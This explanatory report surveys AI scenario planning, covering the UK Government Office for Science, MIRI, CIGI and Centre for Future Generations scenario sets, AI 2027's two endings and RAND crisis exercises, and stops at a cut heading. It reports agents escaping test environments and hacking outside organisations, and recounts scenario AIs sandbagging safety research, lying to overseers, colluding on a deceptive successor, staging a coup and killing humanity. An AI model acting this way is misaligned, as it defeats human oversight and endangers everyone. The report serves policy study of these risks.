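# Scenario Planning for Transformative AI: Government Responses and International Agreements

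## What is scenario planning for transformative AI?

Scenario planning is a family of methods for choosing a strategy when the future is too uncertain to plan for a single version of it. Planners write out several plausible futures and ask how a policy would fare in each. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, lists Shell's energy scenarios, Norway's security planning and the UN climate panel's socio-economic pathways among the models for its own work on AI. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (x-risk means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival) argues for applying the method to AI on the grounds that neither expertise in AI nor forecasting technique yields reliable predictions, and that scenarios can complement forecasts.

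Most scenarios written about the future of AI raise the questions of whether a state will act if it has to choose, and whether rival states that wanted to limit AI together could make an agreement and keep it.

### The terms

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In 2016 Karnofsky, in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, used it for AI that brings about a change comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition specifies the size of the effect but not how the AI works. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encounter the term misunderstand it. A change on the scale of the smartphone would fall far short of the definition.

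Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms the best humans at almost every cognitive task. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, defined it more strictly in August 2026 on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, as AI that is better than the best humans at everything, and also faster and cheaper. Nobody has built such a system, though several companies openly say they are trying. AI could transform society without becoming superintelligent. US officials now use "super intelligence" much more loosely, to mean AI in general. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an even vaguer term for, roughly, AI that can handle as wide a range of tasks as a person can, and people disagree about whether it already exists.

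Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. Agentic AI pursues a goal over many steps and acts on the world with little human direction. Compute is the processing power used to train and run these systems, measured in chips or arithmetic operations (FLOP). The Centre for Future Generations, for instance, sets its threshold for a powerful open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at 10^27 FLOP of training compute.

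An intelligence explosion is rapid progress in which AI systems do the research that builds better AI systems, which then do that research even faster. Kokotajlo concedes that nobody knows how much faster. An earlier and more measurable step is automated AI research and development, which the Centre for Future Generations defines as AI agents able to speed up the whole research process at least threefold.

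By late 2026 agents had come some way towards that. They write large amounts of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, as Kokotajlo told Lawfare, but they have not taken over AI research as a whole. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of software task that the best models finish on their own about half the time. According to the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), that length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. In April, Kokotajlo's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the current doubling time at about four months. If that pace held, the length would have doubled twice more by October, though this is an extrapolation. The tasks are also well defined, and a system that fails half the time should not be left to do important work unsupervised. In July the public learned that agents at OpenAI and Anthropic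 had broken out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations, which neither company had intended.

### Scenarios and their neighbours

In scenario planning, a scenario is a story about one possible future, with no claim about how likely it is. Readers confuse these scenarios with other kinds of work that use the same storytelling format.

*AI 2027*, a story of about 50 pages published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, is a month-by-month forecast. Each step is what the group thought most likely to happen next. The group's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, has a similar format but recommends what governments should do. In a crisis exercise, players take the roles of presidents, company heads and rival governments, and their actions toward each other determine the story. The group has run one such exercise more than 30 times, with laboratory researchers and congressional staff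 among the players. When it opens, an American company has just built a superhuman AI programmer and China has stolen a copy.

The difference between forecasts, recommendations and crisis exercises matters when someone cites one as evidence. A forecast can turn out wrong, but a recommendation isn't a prediction, so it hasn't been proven wrong if nobody follows it. A crisis exercise shows how its players behaved, and a real cabinet might act differently.

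### How analysts build a set of scenarios

The British government has documented its method in unusual detail. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, wrote a first set of AI scenarios in 2023 and published it in 2025. In June 2026, it published a new set with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

The 2023 team started from five "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI and that nobody can yet predict. For each one, it drew an axis between two extreme but plausible outcomes in 2030. Two outcomes on each of five axes give 2^5, or 32, possible worlds. The team then checked every outcome against every other, a technique called morphological analysis, and removed the combinations that were contradictory or implausible, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative,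 and the team wrote each of these up as a full narrative.

For 2026, the office separated AI's effect on jobs from its general adoption, which made six uncertainties: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Each now has a scale from 1 to 5. Take-Off, the most extreme of the new scenarios, scores 5 for capability and 1 for both security and cooperation. Six five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations, so the exercise depends heavily on judgement about which few to write up. The office added one new scenario partly to balance risks and opportunities better.

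The analysts' choice of axes limits which futures the scenarios can describe. At the top of the cooperation scale, states agree on shared governance standards but still compete and build military AI. The scale doesn't include a treaty that limits AI development. The office set the ends of each scale at what it considered plausible by 2030, so leaving out such a treaty reflects a judgement about plausibility. Readers who work only from these five scenarios won't have to consider one.

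For *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025), the Centre for Future Generations chose differently, starting with 25 parameters and keeping nine, each a yes-or-no question. One is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, bind themselves to restrict AI models above some threshold. The nine questions give 512 combinations, which the team narrowed by ruling out certain pairs and triplets of answers, then grouped into about ten types. For example, it ruled out an arms race without automated AI research because it thought governments would be unlikely to treat AI as a security priority without such automation. It also dropped worlds in which powerful models are free to download and no large-scale misuse follows, because it thought the misuse cases were more useful to policymakers, though it did not consider the dropped worlds unlikely. A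 set built this way is not a representative sample of possible futures, so the share of its scenarios that end badly doesn't indicate how likely a bad outcome is.

The Government Office for Science left UK policy responses out of its narratives so that officials could add and test their own. In a stress test, they apply one policy to all five futures and note where it fails. They can also start from a future they want and work backwards to the present, which the office calls backcasting, or introduce a shock. In one suggested shock, the safety checks agreed between government and laboratories turn out not to work, because nobody can test a general intelligence across everything it might do. The Department of Health and Social Care has already adapted the scenarios. It assumed high capability, kept the three scenarios that feature it, made their conditions harsher, and interviewed clinicians,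 regulators and others about whether the results were credible.

### The critical moment

Narratives of this sort mostly describe the state of the world in 2030. They are of limited help in judging whether a government would act, because by then it has already acted or failed to. It is more useful to examine critical moments, the points in a scenario where a government's choice determines what happens next.

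In a simple hypothetical scenario, a leading American laboratory tells the White House that its AI now does most of its research, and that the work goes three times as fast as before. A Chinese laboratory is a few months behind. The president can ignore the report, nationalise the work, or seek a deal with Beijing.

Ignoring it causes no harm that week. The laboratory carries on, and its American competitors hand their own research to AI to keep up. Because research now moves three times as fast, a six-month delay allows as much progress as a year and a half did before. By the time the matter returns to the president, the systems are much stronger, and most of the people who understand them work for the company.

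If the president nationalises the laboratory, the state decides who uses the system and how well to guard it, but the system itself is no safer. The move looks to Beijing like the start of a weapons programme, which gives the Chinese government a strong reason to fund a crash effort of its own or to steal the American model.

A deal would slow both sides, and each would prefer that the other slow first. The Americans could lose their lead, and the Chinese may suspect a trick to keep them in second place. Each government would want proof that the other had really stopped. If the talks take a year, the laboratory will do three years' worth of research in that time unless it pauses during the negotiations.

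The options affect one another. A president who controls the laboratory can more easily promise Beijing that it will stop than one who has left it alone. Whether a deal is available may depend on decisions made years earlier, such as whether to fund tools for checking compliance.

### Scenario scrutiny

Working through even a toy case reveals problems that the phrase "seek an international agreement" hides. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a 2025 blog post from the AI Futures Project, argues for doing this with every large proposal. It distinguishes scenario planning, which explores the range of possible futures, from scenario scrutiny, which means trying to write a plausible story in which a particular plan leaves the world better off. The post claims that many proposals fail this test.

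The fault most relevant to treaties is what they call unfollowed incentives, where a proposal appears to work because some actor passes up something it wants for no stated reason. They test for this by asking whether the world in the scenario is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already taken the actions that best serve its interests, given what the others are doing and the limits it faces. If a draft has two countries racing in March and quietly complying with an agreement in April, it fails the test until the writer explains why neither is looking for a way out.

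They found another example while drafting their own scenario. They wanted the United States and China in their story to agree to a pause before either had built a superhuman programmer, but realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist. So they added a crash programme to develop the technology earlier in the story, and changed their present-day recommendations to match. The same method makes liability law look weak. If a company is two months ahead of a Chinese rival and unsure whether its best system is safe, it is hard to write a believable next step in which the threat of a lawsuit decides what the company does.

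A plan can pass without being endorsed. The post compares a written scenario to the blueprint in a bid for a building contract. A client can reasonably insist on seeing the blueprint and still turn the builder down.

One reader objected that the equilibrium test fails with leaders such as Donald Trump, who in the reader's view act on ego or whim as often as on interest. The AI Futures Project sensibly replied that relying on a major actor to defy its incentives counts against a plan, but not fatally if the planner can argue that the actor really would. Another reader complained that every scenario assumes, without saying so, who is allowed to decide and who can override them. This objection is harder to answer, since in the invented case above the president made every decision, and Congress, the courts and the company's lawyers played no part.

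*AI 2040* has a larger version of the same gap. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". That assumption is legitimate in a recommendation, but it means the scenario doesn't test what the government, its central actor, would do at the critical moment. The story is therefore not evidence that a government would choose that path.

### Vivid and improbable

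The main weakness of scenario planning is that adding detail to a scenario can lower its probability but never raise it. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has about an 11 per cent chance of happening (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). With twenty steps, the chance falls to about 1 per cent.

Added detail makes a scenario less likely, but readers tend to find it more likely because they can picture it more easily. The AI Futures Project concedes this and points to the simulation heuristic, people's habit of rating easily imagined events as more likely. It thinks that anchoring on one scenario is perhaps the biggest risk of writing one. Narrative form makes this worse, because a writer can hardly stop to say that the government nationalises the laboratories with 38 per cent probability. For example, Kokotajlo says that his own median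 date for AGI was 2028 and a co-author's was later, yet he was still explaining to a critic beneath the AI Futures Project's post that the year in the title of *AI 2027* had never been a confident prediction.

The usual remedy is to write several scenarios with different starting points and prefer policies that work in most of them. The Government Office for Science deliberately takes this approach. Because its scenarios for 2030 have to serve every department, they are broad and seldom show who would abandon a shared position, or when.

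This weakness is severe in a forecast but milder in a test of a plan, because an improbable story can still expose a fault that depends little on its improbable details. The lack of verification technology is one such fault. It would weaken a pause in 2028 or 2035, whoever was president, if the rivals signed before they could check on each other. A fault that appears only when one company leads by exactly two months is much less useful to a planner.

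## What do published scenarios assume governments will do?

Published AI scenarios are hard to compare because they differ so much in length, speed and purpose. It helps to look at who in government learns what, when, and what they do in response. *AI 2027* follows its officials month by month. Other scenario sets cover officials in a few lines, deliberately leave them out, or describe what they should do.

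### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's scenario follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In February 2027 OpenBrain briefs the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the government's AI safety institute on Agent-2, a model that triples the pace of the company's research. The officials care most about its skill at hacking. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, and a staffer writes a memo with options ranging from business as usual to nationalisation. The president defers to advisers from the technology industry and only adds security terms to OpenBrain's defence contract. China then steals the model. The president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because the Chinese have moved much of their compute to a hardened site.

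America's allies know much less. OpenBrain had agreed to show its models to the British AI institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as release outside the company, so the British government hears nothing about the models that OpenBrain uses internally.

In *AI 2027*, the White House can see by August 2027 that AI is doing most of the AI research. It tightens export controls on chips, wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and asks the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centres. A much smaller group of officials works on what to do if an AI goes rogue. Diplomats draft ideas for an arms control treaty, but the administration prefers to extend the US lead, and approaches from Beijing produce no agreement. The president wonders whether the systems are on his side, and OpenBrain assures him that they are fully obedient.

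In September the company's safety team finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Copies of the model get better at some safety research when random noise is added to them, which suggests the intact model may have been holding back. Probes also find a lot of internal activity related to deception and AI takeover. The evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind, so the company carries on.

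In October, a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. The White House, already nervous about the speed of progress and the power of one company, puts officials on a joint Oversight Committee with OpenBrain's leadership. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive proposes more safety training and better monitoring while continuing at almost full speed.

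The story then splits into two endings. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending, a difference of only two members' votes. The AI Futures Project attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears, but both are just as present in the race ending, and the story doesn't explain why they prevail in only one. It shows what a narrow decision could lead to, but not which way a real committee would lean. The group wrote the race ending first because it found that course most plausible, and then looked for a more hopeful one.

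### Two endings and two deals

In the AI Futures Project's race ending, a few quick fixes make the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 and very good at giving the committee reassuring evidence. In November 2027 the Chinese leader, frightened by his experts' argument that AI may be misaligned, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. Most Americans favour talks, but OpenBrain's leadership argues against stopping while the US is winning, and the president agrees. Two years of arms build-up follow. In 2029 the two countries make peace by replacing their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both nations to flourish. But the American and Chinese AIs have designed it to serve themselves, and in 2030 it kills off humanity.

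The government is more capable in the slowdown ending. The committee cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, and OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who help establish that the model has been lying. OpenBrain shuts it down and trains a weaker system whose reasoning people can read. To protect the lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act, which lets him direct private industry, to close the five trailing American projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 per cent. None of the companies sues, because their leaders get places in the merged project.

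Even this government can't make a deal with China. In December 2027 China wants a mutual slowdown and is considering war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an inspection agency. The engineers think verification could work, but neither government wants to be seen giving in and each thinks the other might be able to cheat, so they do nothing. In February 2028 the president hears the case for a compromise but chooses to race for outright victory, so the slowdown in the title applies to only one American project and lasts a few months.

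The AIs negotiate a treaty in July 2028. The Chinese system, which is secretly misaligned, betrays its own government in exchange for a share of the resources in space. Both countries agree to install new chips that run only a treaty-enforcing AI, again called Consensus-1. Beijing doesn't know the real terms, although the White House does. By 2030 a coup planned by the AIs brings down the Chinese Communist Party, and a world government forms under obvious American control.

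Human negotiators fail in both endings, and at least one government that signs the eventual treaty has been deceived about what the treaty will enforce. Inspectors can confirm that the old chips are gone, but they can't easily check what the new system on the replacement chips will do, especially when other AIs designed it. This is the most troubling part of the story for anyone planning a real agreement, because it suggests that if states put off negotiating until their AIs are better at it than they are, they may no longer be able to judge what they are signing.

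The happier ending does not settle who governs either. Two of the scenario's authors told Lawfare that nobody controls the AIs in the race ending, while in the slowdown ending they are controlled by the oversight committee, whose members include company heads and the president. That ending leaves open whether the committee gives up its power. The AI Futures Project endorses neither ending and considers the slowdown ending optimistic about the technical problems. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group has since recommended a verified slowdown by the United States and China, with development spread over perhaps a decade.

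In early 2026 AI Futures graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that quantitative measures of progress had advanced at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). In the scenario, the committee votes 30 months after the publication date. At 65 per cent of the pace, that becomes about 46 months, which moves the vote to early 2029. This calculation is crude because progress in the scenario speeds up as AI takes over the research, and one slow year is weak evidence of when that will start. Later in 2026 the group moved its own forecasts slightly earlier (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The grade concerns the pace of AI, and the scenario's predictions about how Washington behaves in 2027 can't be checked yet.

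### MIRI's four scenarios

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sorts possible futures by what governments do. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has shifted its focus from technical AI safety research towards policy.

In Barnett and Scher's Light-Touch scenario, private companies develop AI and governments regulate them lightly, much as they do now. Barnett and Scher have seen no credible account of how this could last. They expect governments to step in once AI matters to armies and economies, and they expect companies to release models that would help terrorists make biological weapons.

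In the US National Project scenario, the US government races to develop advanced AI itself and tries to gain control over AI development worldwide. The scenario draws on the ideas of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic. The project has to keep its lead without starting a war, stop its models from spreading, keep control of the AI, turn its technical lead into a decisive one, and avoid becoming a tool of dictatorship. Failure at any of these could be disastrous. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* resembles a national project that succeeds at nearly all of them.

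Threat of Sabotage, also called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, is a standoff in which countries hold AI back by threatening to wreck any rival project that gets too far ahead. It requires security strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see and interfere with each other's progress. In *AI 2027*, China's hardened site upsets this balance within weeks of the theft.

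In Off Switch and Halt, states first build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI everywhere, and MIRI has since drafted an agreement for doing so. States then impose the halt, which lasts until researchers have good grounds to think that progress can resume without catastrophe, and that could take decades.

None of Barnett and Scher's four scenarios includes a date or a named official who learns something. "Political will" triggers the halt, and they list the question of where it would come from among about 400 research questions. They rate the scenarios on four risks, including "bad lock-in", which means the world gets stuck under harmful conditions, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

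| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Barnett and Scher find only the first of these acceptable. They think that if anyone builds superintelligence soon, humans will by default lose control of it and probably die out. If they are right, almost any delay is worthwhile, and a path with a substantial risk of losing control is unacceptable whatever its other merits.

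If a reader doubts the premise and ignores the loss-of-control column, Off Switch and Halt still scores no worse than any alternative on any other risk, so the case for it doesn't depend on extinction alone. But the ratings are the judgement of Barnett and Scher, who already favour a halt, and the columns leave out its drawbacks. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt would be difficult to carry out, would delay the benefits of AI and isn't a complete strategy. Waiting ten years for better medicine is a small harm if extinction is likely, but if extinction is very unlikely, the wait could lead to many deaths for little gain.

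A reader who is sceptical about extinction should judge the capacity to stop AI separately from a halt itself. The means to monitor and stop AI would also help against terrorism and geopolitical shocks. But whoever runs a worldwide shutdown system could abuse it, a risk consistent with Barnett and Scher's own middling score for lock-in, so they go too far in arguing that nobody should object to humanity having these means. Still, the capacity to stop is reasonable insurance for someone who thinks a halt is premature. The sceptic needn't accept that every other path is intolerable, but should take the high scores for war seriously, since two states can fight over AI that works as intended.

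### Scenarios for policymakers

*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, contains five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, and vary in how fast AI improves and whether one actor dominates its development. In the Plateau and Big AI scenarios, the key decision for governments is whether to let people publish powerful models openly.

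In Plateau, progress slows and the arms race loses its urgency. In one ending, a very large training run disappoints investors, share prices collapse, and AI becomes an ordinary tool. International work on biosecurity advances at a time when no government thinks AI will decide a war. In the other ending, the run succeeds, and within months a company releases a comparable model for anyone to download. Campaigners ask for regulation, but European governments refuse because open models help them run public services without handing over sensitive data. In December 2027 a research collective removes the model's safeguards, and automated hacking hits shops, logistics networks and local councils. The United States, the EU and China rush through harmonised laws against publishing models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP only after attackers have compromised thousands of American servers, by which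 time nobody can recall the copies already in circulation.

Big AI describes an earlier response, in which a series of deepfake crises pushes the United States towards restricting open models by 2027. Investors demand closed systems, and a few companies take over the market. One ending explores what happens if those companies become too powerful for governments to challenge. Together, the two stories suggest that a government can act too late on open models, or act in time but strengthen the firms it will later need to control.

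The Government Office for Science's five scenarios don't specify British policy, but they do include other governments. AI progress slows in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier. Security measures contain most of the harm in Slow Burn but struggle to do so in Open Frontier. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both assume AI that matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth, international standards keep systems mostly secure and labour markets adapt. In Transformation Economy, people are displaced from most work and most of the profits go abroad. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually everything, systems are misaligned, and safety is secondary in the AI race. The office concludes that AI could do serious and even existential harm without government intervention.

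*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) presents the results of a Canadian exercise held in March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, and the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister, brought together about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials. The five scenarios vary by how fast AI improves, how well people can control it and how many developers are at the frontier. In AI Stall, capabilities stay near today's level. In Precarious Precipice, advanced AI mostly obeys its users but makes society fragile. The other three scenarios all include superintelligence. Rival states each control one in Hypercompetition, a single actor controls it in Hyperpower, and nobody controls it in Rogue ASI.

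The report pairs the main danger in each future with a possible response. For the milder futures, it mostly suggests regulation, better cyber defences and help with economic disruption. For all three superintelligence scenarios, it suggests international cooperation. The response to Rogue ASI is to prevent anyone from building an uncontrollable superintelligence, so governments would have to act before the scenario began, based on a forecast. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend starting immediately and suggest that, if the leading AI powers won't cooperate, other governments should lay foundations for agreements that those powers could join later. They explain why governments should do this, but give a less full account of why governments would.

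### Where the responses agree

In the table, a dash means that the scenario doesn't depend on an international agreement. For the CIGI scenarios, the response and agreement columns list recommendations, and the last column gives the expected result or main danger.

| Scenario | Trigger | Government response | International agreement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: *AI 2027*, race | Leaked memo | Committee continues; president refuses a pause | AI-designed deal in 2029, a sham | Humanity dies in 2030 |
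| AI Futures Project: *AI 2027*, slowdown | Leaked memo | Committee slows, US projects merge, race resumes | AI-designed treaty in 2028; China deceived | Committee controls superintelligence |
| Barnett and Scher: Light-Touch | Present course continues | Light regulation | — | Unstable; high risk of misuse and lost control |
| Barnett and Scher: US National Project | AI becomes strategically vital | State-led race for global control | — | High risk of war, lost control and lock-in |
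| Barnett and Scher: Threat of Sabotage | Rival nears a decisive lead | Threats or acts of sabotage | Little needed | Slower AI; high risk of war |
| Barnett and Scher: Off Switch and Halt | Political will | Build the means to stop AI, then stop | Global moratorium | Careful progress; late benefits |
| CFG: Plateau, bright winter | Failed training run | Gradual work on resilience | Voluntary biosecurity framework | AI as an ordinary tool |
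| CFG: Plateau, decentralised mayhem | Wave of cyberattacks | Late ban on publishing large models | Matching US, EU and Chinese laws | Lasting insecurity |
| CFG: Big AI | Deepfake crises | US moves to restrict open models | — | A few firms dominate |
| Government Office for Science: Slow Burn | Progress slows | UK response left blank | — | Little disruption |
| Government Office for Science: Open Frontier | Progress slows, harms spread | UK response left blank | — | Considerable disruption |
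| Government Office for Science: Augmented Growth | Progress continues | UK response left blank | International standards | Economic boom |
| Government Office for Science: Transformation Economy | Progress continues, jobs disappear | UK response left blank | — | Economic tension |
| Government Office for Science: Take-Off | Progress accelerates | UK response left blank | — | Growth with severe risks |
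| Cass-Beggs and da Mota: AI Stall | Progress stops | Promote adoption; strengthen cyber defences | — | Growth; misuse |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota: Precarious Precipice | Advanced AI spreads | Manage disruption | Coordinated regulation | Gradual loss of human influence |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota: Hypercompetition | Rivals control superintelligence | Reduce the risk of conflict | Arms control | Very fast war |
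| Cass-Beggs and da Mota: Hyperpower | One actor controls superintelligence | Build checks on its power | Cooperation so that it serves humanity | Global tyranny |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota: Rogue ASI | Nobody controls superintelligence | Prevent its development | Joint prevention | Existential threat |

When governments act in these scenarios, they tend to do what they can do alone. They guard the leading national project, keep chips and models from rivals, and restrict a product once it has caused public damage. Cooperation that limits rivals comes late or appears as a recommendation. The matching laws that the United States and China pass in Plateau are an exception, but they ban publication, which is fairly easy to agree on because any breach is public and neither state gives up the right to build a stronger model for itself. A limit on development could be broken in secret and would require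 both states to give up that right.

The most important assumption is that political will appears while it can still make a difference. In *AI 2027*, two votes decide whether it does, and human survival depends on the outcome. Barnett and Scher make a halt conditional on political will, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota urge governments to find it. None of these works explains how a cabinet comes to accept large and certain losses to avoid a disputed danger.

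A willing government also has to be competent. In the slowdown ending, the committee has to recognise good evidence, find the right researchers and merge several companies while a rival closes in. Congress issues subpoenas but gets no vote on Agent-4, and no court delays the merger. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), a variant of the story, places two more American companies a month behind OpenBrain, which makes the government's job harder. If the leading firm paused, it would lose first place within weeks, so the government would have to restrain three companies at once. One reader of the variant named competent action by the US government as one of its two main assumptions.

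Officials also have to know that a decision is needed. In *AI 2027*, they get months of briefings on what the models can do, but it is a whistleblower who leaks the evidence that Agent-4 may be working against its makers. Without the leak, the White House might still have set up its committee because it was worried about OpenBrain's power, but the members would have had only the company's assurance that the system was safe.

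## What do crisis exercises show about government decisions?

In a crisis exercise, or tabletop exercise, the players decide what officials do, rather than the writer of a scenario. RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series called Day After AGI, in which 10 to 16 people usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In a two-hour session, an expert briefs the players on the crisis and they discuss the options, then the situation changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again. Each crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise resembles the present.

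Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 sessions and nine scenarios in its series of crisis exercises by October 2025, with more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which runs the series, now puts its total in the hundreds.

The players advise a president who never appears, so the exercises show what advice a president might get, but not whether the president would take it. In *AI 2027*, it is the president who turns down a deal with China.

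### Rivalry or cooperation

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions that open with a cyberattack of unknown origin. The attack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks.

The players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also prevent Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. Against terrorists, they might want a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China near Taiwan while asking it for close cooperation, so an early wrong guess could rule out the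 right response later. The players also said they would be more inclined to take aggressive measures if they didn't know whether more attacks were coming.

A week later in the scenario, the groups learned that AI agents nobody controls had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems around the world and were taking over factories. All four groups now considered international cooperation, including with China, vital. They also wanted to hit back, and their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and couldn't agree on whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous.

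This agreement on cooperation depended on the script, which established with certainty that an AI had acted alone. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the evidence against Agent-4 stays circumstantial and the committee splits. Real officials might spend months arguing about whether an AI had acted alone, and those who suspected China would have little reason to ask for its help.

In every session, at least some players also wanted plans for quickly developing and deploying AI for cyber defence. This suggests that a disaster may not lead to a halt, because people who have just seen AI run out of control may conclude that they need better AI.

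*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions that begin with a race instead of an attack. In the scenario, American intelligence finds that the Chinese Communist Party plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached it already and asks for government support.

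Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to counter its progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about safety were prepared to give up some of the American advantage for a working understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. Players often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and they discussed giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

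The two scenarios suggest that officials would agree more readily to work with China after an AI has escaped than while they could still prevent the escape. By then cooperation may achieve little, and many Robot Insurgency players doubted that an effective response was still possible. The comparison is weak evidence, because the scenarios differ in much more than timing. A government also concedes less by helping to contain rogue agents than by giving up part of its lead, so even the unanimous groups in Robot Insurgency hadn't agreed to anything like a treaty limiting AI.

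### What the players lacked

Players often had no way to check what others told them about AI. In Two Moonshots, they had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the American company, which wanted the government's help, had really built AGI.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises in which European officials had the same difficulty. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, developed three sessions for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members while criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for cyberattacks. In the scenario, the players' government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. The players couldn't test the model independently, so they relied on the developer's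 account of its risks. Acting against the company also meant admitting a failure of governance and turning against a strategic asset.

In the second turn, an equally capable competing open-weight model with few safeguards appeared. The government's leverage over FlowGPT's developer didn't help it deal with this model. The officials lost time debating whether they faced a national crisis because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They needed international cooperation but found negotiations too slow. A two-turn exercise can't show how long real talks would take, but the complaint is plausible, and it is a reason to negotiate before a crisis. The officials also had to consider whether to share intelligence about the threat only with trusted partners or also with potential adversaries.

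The American players in Robot Insurgency wanted to switch off dangerous machines without switching off everything, and doubted that their government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable. Private companies own and run many of them, and some of the robots may come from abroad. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, and two groups discussed what this would mean for security and civil rights. Players in all four sessions wanted backups for critical infrastructure and saw a need to set up a back channel to Beijing in advance for dealing with a rogue AI. One group pointed out that such an AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks the government would use to coordinate its response.

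They also felt that the United States had not done the thinking needed to plan how to find and shut down compromised systems. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, did bring agencies together to plan for an AI arms race with China, with possible outcomes ranging from trade wars to real wars and even AGI, according to Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*. But a plan for competing with China would be of limited use against an AI that neither country controls.

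Players in an AI-related crisis may give priority to measures that aren't specific to AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The capability players most wanted was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help against any new disease. One of the main issues they discussed was whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them.

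These lists of missing capabilities are the most useful product of the exercises because they depend less on the players' politics. A back channel that doesn't exist, for example, is unavailable to hawks and doves alike. But the researchers set out to learn what players wished they had, and players could wish for one capability without giving up another. The lists are therefore a poor guide to what a government with a limited budget should buy first. As a better test, Smith and colleagues suggest running the scenario again with players who can trace the attack quickly and seeing how much that helps.

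### Games in which someone plays China

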